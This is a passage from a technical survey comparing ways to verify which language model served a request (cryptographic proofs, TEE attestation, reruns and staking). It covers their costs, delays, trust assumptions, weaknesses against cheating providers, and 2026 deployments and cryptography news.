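*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check small parts of a request's computation without running the model. The provider records all the activations of a run (the execution trace) and commits to them with Merkle trees. A trusted commitment to the weights already exists. The checker picks a random value in the output layer, and the provider reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that produced it, and the weights between them. The checker repeats this one calculation, then picks one of the previous layer's values at random and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

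The checker follows a whole path because single random checks often miss the fraud. Two related models compute similar values in their early layers, so a check there is likely to pass even if one model has been swapped for the other. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the checker already knows.

For Llama 2 7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.36 seconds to check it. The path proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof, and it discloses some of the weights.

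How much protection this gives depends on what the provider commits to. If it runs a different model and submits that model's real trace, the values conflict with the committed weights at many points. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, whose weights are very similar, the average discrepancy grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and checks along random paths consistently detected it.

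A more capable cheat would fabricate a trace to fit a false answer. The team tried this by adjusting the model's input step by step until the output was close to a target. None of about 3.5 million paths through the resulting traces came close to passing. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the intermediate values to match, but this also left detectable errors. These experiments show that some natural forgeries fail, but do not rule out better ones.

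*Seal, Then Sample* notes that a committed trace can contain invalid computation outside the part someone checks. In the worst case, the provider changes a single value, and in a layer of 4,096 values, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. Even if the checker tests one path for every request, deterring a cheat of this kind worth half a cent requires a stake of about $20, and deterring one worth $1 million requires about $4.1 billion. Testing 1,000 paths per request would raise the chance of detection to about 22%, but the proof could grow to 3.4 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary traces from language models as an open problem.

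### Copied answers, collusion and new identities

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a statistical check with rules for a network whose members do not trust one another. It divides a model into slices, each held by a group of machines. For every request, a publicly checkable random draw selects one machine in each group to run its slice and several others to verify it. The verifiers use the fast parallel pass. Requests look the same to a machine whether it is generating or verifying.

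A verifier that saw the provider's numbers too early could copy them. VeriLLM therefore makes each verifier publish a Merkle root of its own numbers before it receives the provider's. The verifier then commits to its verdict, and after that a random draw decides which of its numbers it must reveal. A verifier that skipped the work would have no correct numbers to reveal. Copying is still possible if one operator has verifiers in the groups that check two consecutive slices. The output of the first slice is the input of the second, so the operator could pass that input back to its verifier for the first slice and save it the work.

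Verifiers can also collude. If 20% of them do, they form a majority in about 6% of random committees of five. A rejected provider can therefore appeal to a larger committee, and loses a fee if the appeal fails. A committee that errs at most once in a thousand cases needs about 125 members if two thirds of all verifiers are honest, and about 350 if only 60% are, according to Wang and colleagues' formula. Appeals should be rare, but each could cost far more than the disputed reply.

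Relying on an honest majority offers no protection if one operator can register a thousand machines under different names. VeriLLM requires a deposit for each machine, and its analysis allows for random selection weighted by stake, so that an operator gains nothing by splitting one deposit among many names. A cheat who returns under a new name must also pay another deposit. Withdrawals take effect only after a waiting period, so a provider cannot remove its money while a check is pending.

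A provider with two identities can also use one to challenge the other's false result and recover its stake as the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten note that networks destroy part of each confiscated stake to prevent this.

Wang and colleagues estimate the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference. Their breakdown for a 7-billion-parameter model gives 2.6%, with the verifiers' parallel pass taking 33 milliseconds and inference taking 1,278. Recording one task on the Optimism network costs another 0.32 cents, which is high if the cheating it prevents would have saved half a cent.

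VeriLLM also compares the reply's tokens with the recomputed results, so it can catch small-model text that TOPLOC would miss. It is more likely to catch such text when the verifiers compare more positions, because small and large models often choose the same next token.

| Method | Data the provider sends | Cost of a check | Reported errors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One parallel pass, up to 100 times faster than generation | None on 2,000 prompts | A small model's text with a genuine fingerprint; 8-bit arithmetic on different hardware |
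| Token-DiFR | Only the reply | A comparison with a trusted copy of the model | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | Slight deviations in short replies |
| Sampled paths | About 3.4 MB | 12 ms, without running the model | No forged trace passed in the attacks on Llama 2 7B | A trace with only a few altered values |
| VeriLLM | Activations between slices, with hashes and signatures | 2.6% of inference time, plus 0.32 cents per task | 0.15% of attacks missed, 1.9% false alarms | Fraud that a colluding majority of verifiers approves |

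### Penalties for honest providers

If a fraction p of requests is checked and each check wrongly accuses an honest provider with probability f, the provider loses pfS per request on average, where S is the stake. With VeriLLM's false alarm rate of 1.9%, a stake of 52 cents and checks on 1% of requests, the average loss is about a hundredth of a cent. A service with a million requests a day would face about 190 wrongful penalties, worth $99 in total. It could absorb this loss unless customers took each penalty as evidence of fraud. With the $104 million stake, the same error rate would cost an honest provider about $20,000 per request, so nobody would offer the service.

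False alarms also weaken deterrence slightly, because an honest provider can lose its stake. The condition becomes S > g(1 − pd)/(p(d − f)), which raises the required stake from 52 cents to 53.

Penalties depend so little on the last fraction of a per cent in d that it makes sense to choose lenient limits. In Wang and colleagues' sensitivity tests, relaxing one of VeriLLM's four limits reduced false alarms from 1.9% to 1.1% but raised the share of missed attacks from 0.15% to 0.55%. That would hardly change the required stake, although a careful cheat would have more room to stay within the limits.

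Repeating a failed check before slashing a provider's stake would reduce wrongful penalties from random errors. If the two checks were independent, an honest provider would fail both only about once in 2,800 cases. But Ong and colleagues warn that customers could search for prompts that make rounding errors grow unusually fast. An honest provider might fail every check on such a prompt, and a competitor could send it repeatedly to destroy the provider's stake.

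## Cost, delay, remaining trust and deployment compared

Suppose a user sends Maverick a request of 1,024 tokens, including the reply, and the provider rents H100s for an assumed $2.50 an hour each. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so the proof takes about 9.3 GPU-seconds and costs about 0.65 cents. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving, so serving the request takes about 0.13 GPU-seconds and costs about 0.009 cents.

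Confidential computing adds little to the cost of serving a reply. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of throughput at 1% to 3% on a well-configured server. Rerunning every request doubles the cost, and rerunning a random 1% of requests raises it by 1%. The totals below include the cost of serving the reply.

| Route | Cost of 1,000 requests | Multiple of the unverified cost | What the provider or checker gets for it |
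|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 9.0 cents | 1 | Replies only |
| Attested machine | 9.1–9.3 cents | 1.01–1.03 | Signed evidence of the software each machine loaded |
| Rerunning 1% of requests | 9.1 cents | 1.01 | A check of about ten replies, and a deterrent if there is a stake |
| Rerunning every request | 18 cents | 2 | A comparison for every reply |
| Proving every request | $6.55 | 73 | By default, proof of the integer model's top choice for one next token per request |

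The figures come from different machines, so they support only order-of-magnitude comparisons. Asad and Grunseid tested other models on B200s with patched software, and Maverick on eight H100s would probably lose more performance, because Hopper GPUs cannot encrypt the fast links between them. The cost of serving falls as the server gets busier, to about 6.9 cents per thousand requests at the heaviest load in the FlashProve tests, where the multiple for proofs rises to 95. The hourly price must also cover the 24 processor cores and 290 gigabytes of main memory that the prover uses alongside the GPU. The one-time commitment to the weights adds little, since it takes 39 minutes on an H100, costs about $1.63 and covers some 16 million requests.

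The methods also differ in what they check. An attestation applies to every reply from the machine but does not check any of the arithmetic. A rerun repeats the whole computation. FlashProve covers a whole reply only in its optional, looser mode.

### Costs outside the GPU

Proofs cost money to send and check. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, sending a thousand 18.78-megabyte proofs costs 94 cents, ten times as much as serving the replies. Checking one takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. If a processor core costs 4 cents an hour, a thousand checks cost about 23 cents, more than twice the cost of running the model again on a busy server. Proofs therefore don't save the checker money on short requests, but they let someone with an ordinary computer and no access to the weights check replies that would otherwise take eight H100s to verify.

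Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use from confidential mode, which reserves only a fixed 700 megabytes of memory on a B200. But the mode disables the tools engineers use to find out why a GPU program is slow, because detailed timings could leak secrets. The performance loss it causes can also be hard to measure. One early run showed a loss of 16% on a workload that actually loses 2%, because previous jobs had left the GPU in an abnormal state.

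A deposit costs its owner the interest it could have earned elsewhere. The previous section assumed that a cheat saves half a cent per request, which corresponds to very roughly 57,000 tokens. On the short request here, a provider can save at most 0.009 cents, so with the same chance of exposure a stake of 0.94 cents is enough to deter it. If the provider must lock up that stake for a seven-day window, at 5% annual interest it loses about 0.9 cents per thousand requests, ten times the cost of rerunning 1% of them. With a ten-minute window the loss is negligible, so for cheap requests the length of the window can affect the price more than the checking does.

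Overhead ratios can be much higher for small models. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, timed proofs of the simple statistical models that banks use to score loans. One with 110 parameters took 4.7 microseconds to run and 594 milliseconds to prove with a tool called ezkl, a ratio of more than 100,000. The ratio is this high because ezkl pads each job to a standard size. Five image models with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds to prove. Even so, half a second on a desktop computer is negligible for a loan decision, while a ratio of 72 is more of an obstacle for a chat service that answers millions of requests.

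### When a user can rely on the answer

The client checks the attestation before it sends the prompt, so the user can act on the reply as soon as it arrives.

With a proof, the user can read the reply at once but has to wait before relying on it. Proving and checking take about four minutes in all for a FlashProve batch of 24 such requests, and a little over a minute for a request proved alone. Virani wrote in *AZR* (May 2026) that proofs for large language models take hours, which makes them impractical for interactive use. That estimate is out of date for short requests, though four minutes is still a long time in a conversation.

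With optimistic verification, the wait depends on the challenge window. Virani gives opML the seven-day window that Optimism uses and treats it as a basic weakness of the method, whereas Conway and Yao expected less than ten minutes. Seven days is about 2,500 times as long as FlashProve's four minutes, while ten minutes is only two and a half times as long, so the comparison depends almost entirely on a setting that the service chooses. A user who acts before the window closes risks relying on a false answer. Virani gives the example of a software agent that manages a $50,000 position on a blockchain. If the agent trades on a false answer, the trade stands even if the provider loses its stake.

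If the provider reruns a random 1% of requests, or has others rerun them, the replies to the other 99% become final unchecked. The user still has a reason to expect honesty, which is enough for a chatbot but may not be enough for a single important decision.

Delays add up for agents that call a model many times. An agent that makes 200 calls in sequence and waits four minutes for each proof would spend more than 13 hours waiting. It could instead keep working while it verifies in the background, and wait only for the last proof, but then it must be able to undo everything it did after a false reply. Attestation avoids both the long wait and the need to undo work.

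The methods also differ in what can be done if someone discovers a fault after a result is final. If a chip's signing key has leaked, the owner of an old attestation cannot tell whether the chip or a thief signed it. If a proof-checking program had a bug, the owner of a stored proof can run a corrected program on the same file. Under optimistic verification, the evidence may also survive, but the provider can withdraw its money once the challenge window has closed.

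### Who can check, and who sees the prompt

Anyone with a FlashProve proof, the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof at any later date without the provider's help. Scaramuzza and colleagues regard this as the main reason to use proofs. An attestation is generated in response to one client's random number, although auditors can still examine saved reports. Only people with the weights, the prompt and enough hardware can rerun the computation.

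Scaramuzza and colleagues say that both proofs and TEEs keep inputs confidential, but in their example a bank runs its own model on its customers' data and wants to hide both from an auditor. Of the two methods, only a TEE can hide a user's prompt from the provider of a remote service.

Secure multi-party computation is a purely cryptographic alternative in which several companies each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and compute on the shares together. It protects the prompt as long as the companies do not collude, but it is extremely slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Priveri, a system of this type that took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama 2 7B. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take more than an hour.

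Weights can stay secret under attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, but not from whoever does a rerun.

A proof also covers only the request it belongs to, so a provider could prove every request that an auditor sends and serve everyone else with a different model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly ran software that reduced emissions when it detected a test. The gap closes if every user receives a proof, or if the provider cannot predict which requests it will have to prove.

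### What the user still has to trust

Scaramuzza and colleagues write that proofs relocate trust instead of removing it. The same is true of the other routes.

| Route | Remaining trust | If that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker | A design flaw or a leaked key allows false reports with valid signatures |
| Attestation | The operator of the building | Someone with brief access to the machine can forge its reports |
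| Attestation | The attested code | An intruder can read prompts or change replies while the report stays valid |
| Proof | The cryptographic assumptions | A provider can prove false statements |
| Proof | The verifier code | The checker accepts files that it should reject |
| Proof | The right commitment | The proof is valid but concerns another model |
| Incentives | An honest checker who looks | False results become final |
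| Incentives | An adequate stake | Cheating pays even if the provider is caught |
| Incentives | A fair adjudicator | Honest providers lose deposits, or cheats keep theirs |

The routes are not equally demanding, even if they have the same number of rows. A suspicious user can check the verifier code and, for an open model, the commitment. The user can't inspect the inside of a chip or watch a data centre, so has to trust companies that the provider selected.

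Some proof systems, including those that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested, also require trust in the participants of a setup ceremony, a one-time procedure that generates public parameters from a secret number. The participants are supposed to destroy the number afterwards, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Proof systems that use only hashes don't need this ceremony.

Customers can also end up trusting one company for several steps. When Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began selling confidential inference in September 2026, it registered the approved measurements of its hardware and software with Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks whether a machine matches them. If the machine has an Intel processor, a customer who uses this service trusts Intel to make the chip, certify its key and judge the machine's report. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference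 so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026), customers can also do the check with open-source tools, but they still have to trust Intel for the chip and its key.

The incentive route depends more on people than on technology. Whether an honest checker exists, and whether a vote among other providers is fair, can change from month to month as companies join and leave. Cryptographic assumptions usually hold for decades, though they can fail suddenly.

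### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

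Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and are unrelated to papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published shortly before. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in its own notice the same day, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies' statement does not settle whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected.

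That matters because elliptic curves appear in all three routes. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use elliptic-curve signatures for their attestation reports. Among the proof systems, zkLLM, NanoZK and ezkl commit to data with elliptic curves, while Sable and FlashProve use hashes. Dispute protocols such as opML identify a false step by comparing hashes, but the parties sign their blockchain transactions, and Bitcoin and Ethereum both use elliptic curves for those signatures. The announcement is a reason to ask what would happen to each route if one of its components were broken, though it is not evidence that any of them is.

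Forged signatures would harm attestation most. Someone who could compute a chip maker's private key from its public key could sign reports for any software without touching a machine. The same ability would let a thief withdraw deposits from a staking network or sign a false result in an honest provider's name. Breaking elliptic-curve commitments would let a provider prove false statements, but it would not affect hash-based proofs.

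The news is mildly reassuring for hash-based proofs. The NIST standards that the companies describe as unaffected include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, so a serious weakness in those functions would have affected it. However, some provers use newer hash functions that take less computation to prove, and the standard does not include these.

An eavesdropper can record encrypted prompts on their way to a TEE today and decrypt them years later if the key exchange is broken. That would compromise the privacy of the prompts but not the integrity of the replies, because the eavesdropper cannot alter what the user has already received.

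The routes would also differ in how fast they could recover if their cryptography were broken. A proof system is software, and in the framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues an auditor can switch from an elliptic-curve prover to a hash-based one without changing the rest of the process. Their example for a bank still uses elliptic curves, because an audit stays relevant for five to ten years and projections put a sufficiently powerful quantum computer further off than that. This reasoning leaves out weaknesses that ordinary computers can exploit, which would undermine it much sooner. Chip makers have less freedom, because the identity key that begins the chain of signatures is part of the silicon. Firmware might be able to add a post-quantum signature to existing machines, but a thorough change probably requires new chips.

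A post-quantum scheme can still be insecure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also presented a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher whose full version confidential GPUs use to encrypt their traffic. Neither result affected a production system.

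### What is running and what is only announced

Attestation is the only route that large AI companies have begun to sell for inference. Cohere's service went live on 16 September 2026 as an option within Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. It pairs an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere charges nothing extra for it, which fits the low overheads that Asad and Grunseid measured, though companies also set prices to promote products.

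Manoj Govindassamy, a director at Cohere, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere intends to publish its full serving software so that auditors can confirm that it does not leak data. Until then, a customer can verify that the approved software is running but has to trust Cohere, and anyone else who has seen the code, about what it does.

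OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in attested hardware that OpenAI's staff cannot look into. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, traces it to Private Intelligence, a programme for businesses that OpenAI introduced on 29 September. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), adds that the product is in alpha and has no published price. The other part of Private Intelligence automates safety reviews, so that staff can complete them without seeing the underlying text.

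Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference, but the product it announced in September 2026 instead stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and sends them any alerts from automated monitoring. This limits what Anthropic retains but does not show which model answered.

The companies are selling privacy, and evidence of which model ran is a by-product. Kerner connects Cohere's launch with reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention policy. If customers are paying for privacy, that helps explain why attestation is ahead in deployment.

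As far as anyone can measure, the market is still small. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, which amounts to no more than 125 billion tokens a day. Phala alone handled roughly a third or more of that before its removal, so changes at one company can shift the total considerably. The estimate leaves out customers who deal directly with a provider, as Cohere's do, so it is a poor measure of use by large businesses.

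Proof systems for large models exist as code and early results. FlashProve is a prototype. Anthropic suggests uses for it ranging from consumer products to Anthropic's own internal security, but the release does not attach proofs to answers from Claude, its commercial model. Sable is a tool for auditors, and Attestable's results are still alpha. Tools for small models are more mature, and ezkl already runs on an ordinary workstation.

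Although staking is the most established of the three mechanisms overall, it is the least established for large models. Optimism and Arbitrum have settled blockchain transactions this way for years, with real money at risk. For AI, the published evidence comes mostly from experiments, such as opML's challenge on a local copy of Ethereum. Virani labels several results for a 7-billion-parameter model as projections from earlier benchmarks and published scaling laws. Manifold Labs operates a network of anonymously owned machines but checks them by attestation.

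### Dated forecasts

Few people in the field commit to dates. The firmest dates are in the companies' own plans. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They had previously expected the move to take several years. The commitment covers their own systems, and moving attestation to post-quantum cryptography would also require chip makers to switch. Cohere has given no date for publishing its software.

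On 26 November 2026, 凤凰网 predicted that verifiable privacy could soon go from being an advantage to being a requirement for companies selling AI to businesses. No figures support the prediction, but the launches by Cohere and OpenAI within ten weeks of each other lend it some support.

Forecasts about proofs have quickly become outdated, as Virani's judgement did within six months. Assuming that the recent trend will continue would be just as rash. The cost of proving, per token and per weight, fell about fiftyfold between zkLLM and FlashProve. Another fall of that size would reduce FlashProve's overhead from 72 to about 1.4, and a prover is unlikely to get that close to the cost of running the model alone.

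## Combining the three routes

Producing a proof will probably continue to take more computation than the inference it verifies, and relying on an attestation will still require trusting whoever houses the machine. Several designs therefore combine the routes so that one can catch what another misses. How well this works depends on the rule for accepting an answer and on whether the checks can fail for the same reason.

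Suppose one check misses 5% of false answers and another misses 10%. If every answer has to pass both, and the checks fail independently, a false answer gets through with a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If passing either check is enough, a cheating provider that can choose its check will pick the weaker one and succeed 10% of the time, and one that can try both will succeed 14.5% of the time. However, requiring both checks also rejects more honest answers. With false alarm rates of 1% and 2%, it rejects about 3% of them, compared with 0.02% when either check is enough.

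A service can adopt the weaker rule unintentionally. If a client accepts an attested reply whenever the proof is late, it effectively requires only the attestation, because a cheating provider can always delay the proof.

Extra checks can also make a prompt less private, since it can leak from every machine that holds it. If each of two attested machines has a 1% chance of leaking the prompt, sending it to both and comparing their answers raises the risk to about 2%.

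### Checks that fail together

The figure of 0.5% holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose both compare the model with the same published commitment, and there is a 2% chance that this commitment belongs to a 4-bit copy instead of the advertised model. Both checks would pass the copy in that case, which raises the overall miss rate to about 2.5%.

A shared operator has a similar effect. If the company that owns the server also runs the only machine that repeats the computation, it can defeat both checks with one dishonest decision. Shared code is harder to avoid, because a rerun normally needs the same software as the original run for the results to match exactly, so the rerun will repeat any mistake in that software. A rerun can still catch an intruder who altered the weights on one server, if the checker's copy is unaltered.

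*IMMACULATE* describes an audit that needs no trusted hardware, but its prototype runs the reference calculation inside an Intel TDX machine. Adding that prototype to a service that already relies on TDX would leave Intel as a common point of failure.

Average miss rates are also a poor guide to a deliberate attack. An operator with a stolen attestation key passes the attestation every time, so only the other check can catch the operator, and the miss rate in the example rises from 0.5% to 10%.

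### Attested answers that stay open to dispute

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines all three routes for AI services on a blockchain. The provider runs the model in a TEE and publishes the reply with an attestation that includes hashes of the prompt and the reply. The user can accept the reply provisionally after about half a second. During a challenge window, anyone can rerun the request and dispute the result by bisection. The provider must also give cryptographic proofs for some randomly chosen requests, and it loses its stake if a proof fails.

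The evidence comes from a simulation that modelled H100s in confidential mode using NVIDIA's performance figures, which implied a slowdown of 15% to 20%. The team's claim of 99% of ordinary throughput excludes this slowdown. With spot-checks on 1% of requests, the team reports an average delay of 0.8 seconds, compared with more than 1,200 seconds for each request when every request to a 7-billion-parameter model is proved. Proving 1% of requests at 1,200 seconds each would add 12 seconds to the average, so either the simulated spot-checks must be much smaller than full proofs or the average must exclude them.

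The published algorithm also checks fewer requests than the stated 1%. It gives each batch a 1% chance of being checked, and a check covers only one request from the batch. In a batch of 100, each request therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing a proof. Without active challengers, the stake would have to be about 10,000 times the gain from cheating instead of about 100 times.

With ether at $3,000, the reported cost is $0.07 per query, of which $0.05 is for posting data to Ethereum and $0.02 is for checking the attestation's signature. This excludes the GPU and the spot-checks. Chan and colleagues put the cost of checking one proof on Ethereum at $45, so spot-checking 1% of queries would add $0.45 per query. However, they also say that a proof check uses about nine times as much gas as a signature check. By that ratio, a proof check would cost about $0.18, and spot-checks would add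 less than $0.002 per query. Even without spot-checks, $0.07 is almost 800 times the cost of serving a short Maverick request, which is tolerable for a financial trade but not for a chat.

The layers protect the user at different times. If someone has stolen a chip's key, challenges and spot-checks can still catch a forged reply later, but a trading program that acts after half a second relies on the attestation alone. Private prompts weaken the design further because outsiders see only a hash of the prompt and cannot rerun the request to check the reply.

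### Reruns of requests that outsiders cannot read

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this problem by letting strangers rerun an encrypted request. The system uses EigenLayer, through which people who have staked ether to secure Ethereum can pledge the same stake to other services.

Each request fixes the program, GPU type, driver version, sampling rule and seed. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and reply, and publishes the request and reply in encrypted form. If someone challenges the result, a committee of verifiers repeats the computation. Each verifier starts a TEE and proves to a group of key holders that it is running the approved program. Each key holder has one share of the decryption key, and the TEE needs a minimum number of shares to rebuild the key. The program then decrypts the request,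 runs the model and compares its reply with the operator's byte for byte. The operator keeps its stake if at least two thirds of the committee report a match.

In tests with 1,000 prompts on two H100 servers, all 10,000 runs matched exactly. They also matched when the batch size varied by 20% or the GPU ran other work at the same time. The true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Faulty memory caused mismatches during development until the team made sure error correction was on, so an honest operator with a bad memory chip could lose its stake. None of the outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator.

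This restriction keeps the overhead small. The deterministic matrix routines ran at 95% to 99% of the speed of NVIDIA's own, and latency for the whole model rose by 1.8%. The test used batches of eight requests, fewer than a busy commercial server would handle. Verde's RepOps library has much higher overhead, but it produces identical results on different types of GPU.

EigenAI uses reruns to establish whether a reply is correct, stakes to punish cheating, and TEEs to keep the request secret during a dispute. If a TEE fails, verifiers can still check replies, but prompts may leak. Someone who stole a chip's attestation key could pose as an approved TEE, collect the shares of the decryption key, and decrypt every published request that used it. Changing the decryption key regularly limits how many requests such a theft would expose.

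The operator is a more immediate privacy risk. Alves and colleagues list it among the parties that never see the plain text, but it needs that text to run the model. Only a TEE on the operator's own server could hide the text from the operator, and an attestation from such a TEE is an optional part of the receipt.

The voting rule also protects users better than it protects operators. One honest verifier can notice a false reply, but the committee decides the verdict, and the design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake. Colluding verifiers need two thirds of the votes to get a false reply accepted, but just over one third to get an honest operator punished.

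### Test tokens hidden among the prompt

A service that already hides the prompt from the provider can use the same secrecy to check the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to do this. Most of the team work at the company Ritual.

The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and sets the model's attention so that the prompt and the test tokens do not affect each other. A trusted party has already computed the scores the right model gives these tokens. The provider cannot tell the test tokens from the others, so it has to run the right model on every token or risk returning the wrong scores.

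The scores identify a model precisely. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, scores from honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total. Scores from a copy trained for one more step differed by at least 471, and those from an 8-bit copy by at least 3,499.

The main weakness is that the provider can skip tokens and still pass. With 100 prompt tokens and three test tokens, a provider that skips one prompt token at random passes 97% of the time, although it saves only 1% of the work. If it skips half the prompt tokens, it still passes about 12% of the time.

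The other protocol closes this gap by also adding one of 100 noise patterns to the prompt tokens. A small trained program recovers the pattern from the provider's results, so a provider that skips a token has to guess the pattern. The program is right about 99% of the time. If its errors at different tokens were independent, it would make at least one mistake on 72% of 128-token prompts that the provider processed honestly, and the user would wrongly reject those results. Pal and colleagues got their best results by using the same pattern for every token in a prompt. That may reopen the gap, because a provider could reuse one token's encrypted result for a token it skipped, and the copy would contain the right pattern.

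If a provider does its own sampling, neither protocol stops it from choosing a convenient token at temperatures above zero. Both also need public weights and someone trustworthy to compute the reference scores. If multi-party computation hides the prompt, the companies involved can still see the test tokens if they all collude, and can then process only those tokens correctly.

Speed is no longer a strong argument for this approach. With multi-party computation, it was about 17 times faster than zkLLM at producing one token, but FlashProve has since improved on zkLLM by a much larger factor.

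Pal and colleagues also suggest hiding the test tokens with a TEE, which is much faster, so that the user does not have to rely on attestation alone. This would catch an uncompromised machine that loaded the wrong weights. It would do little against an operator who has broken the TEE, because anyone who can read the prompt can pick out the test tokens.

### Proving a random 1% of requests

Random proving combines a cryptographic proof with a penalty. The provider signs a receipt for every reply, containing a hash of the prompt, the reply, the settings and the weight commitment. It publishes a Merkle root of all the receipts at regular intervals, such as every hour, and users can check that theirs are included. A public random draw then selects 1% of the requests, and the provider has to prove that it computed the replies to them correctly.

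At FlashProve's overhead of 72, the total cost is 1 + 0.01 × 72 = 1.72 times the cost of serving alone. Song describes the baseline for that overhead as the time a server takes to process the tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. Generating tokens one by one takes longer, so 1.72 is probably too high for requests with long replies.

That figure is too low for a system like Sable, whose provider has to serve the integer model on every request because it does not know which requests it will have to prove. According to Solberg's measurements, this alone raises the cost of serving to about 1.7 times the original. Proving 1% of requests adds about 0.9 times the original cost, for a total of 2.6 times.

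The provider must not know the sample in advance. Otherwise it could run the right model on the selected 1% and a cheaper one on the rest, and every proof would pass. It must also be unable to influence the draw. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are false and the draw selects ten. There is about a 35% chance that none of the ten is false. If the draw were derived from a hash of the provider's own receipts, the provider could keep reordering them until it got such a sample, which would take about three attempts on average. A missing proof also has to count as a failure, or the provider could blame a crash whenever the draw selected a false reply.

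The same problem arises when a system samples steps within a single reply. By default, Song's system takes 315 samples, enough to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts by a provider that computes its own draw. With an outside random seed, it takes 153 but aims for a lower level of security. Both sample sizes are meant to catch a provider that skips at least half the work. Catching one that skips as little as 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving as the default.

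*IMMACULATE* keeps the sample secret by disguising the auditor as an ordinary user. The auditor receives a reply with a commitment to the model's scores, then immediately reveals itself and demands a proof. If the server cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches only 1% of false replies, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. To avoid accusing honest providers, the audit tolerates up to three flagged replies a day. With 3,000 audits a day, a server cheating at this rate has about a 35% chance of exceeding the limit on any one day and about a 95% chance within a week.

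Recording the commitments reduced throughput by at most 1% in the prototype. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, but fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. The scheme fails if the provider can recognise the auditor, for instance by its account or the style of its questions. A public draw over all receipts avoids this risk because no auditor has to send disguised requests.

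Only the penalty protects the 99% of requests that nobody proves. If a proof always exposes a false reply, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain from cheating to meet the deterrence condition. The same penalty deters cheating on many requests in one batch if a provider who is caught also forfeits its gains on the others. For a known company, a contractual fine could replace a stake.

### Which combination suits which use

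The table adds further checks to attestation for the 1,000 short Maverick requests priced in the previous section.

| Combination | Cost of 1,000 requests | What it adds to attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, with reruns of 1% | 9.2–9.4 cents | A sample check that does not depend on the provider's chip |
| Attestation, with proofs of 1% | 15.6–15.8 cents | The same, without giving the checker the weights |
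| Attestation, with a proof of every request | About $6.55 | A check of every request |
| Optimistic TEE-Rollup | $70, plus serving | A public record that outsiders can dispute |

Virani suggests choosing a method for each request by a score that adds up the money at stake, the exposure to attack and the sensitivity of the data. This avoids generating proofs for trivial requests, but anyone who can manipulate the score can send a valuable request to the weakest check, which Virani lists as an open problem. A single score also obscures which risks are present, and different risks need different tools. For example, a sensitive prompt needs a TEE even if little money is at stake.

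For private chat, attestation should therefore come first. A strict client and a public log of approved software are the additions most worth having, and they add almost no overhead per request. Proofs and stakes do little for privacy. Storing encrypted prompts for later disputes, as EigenAI does, creates a risk that an ordinary user has little reason to accept.

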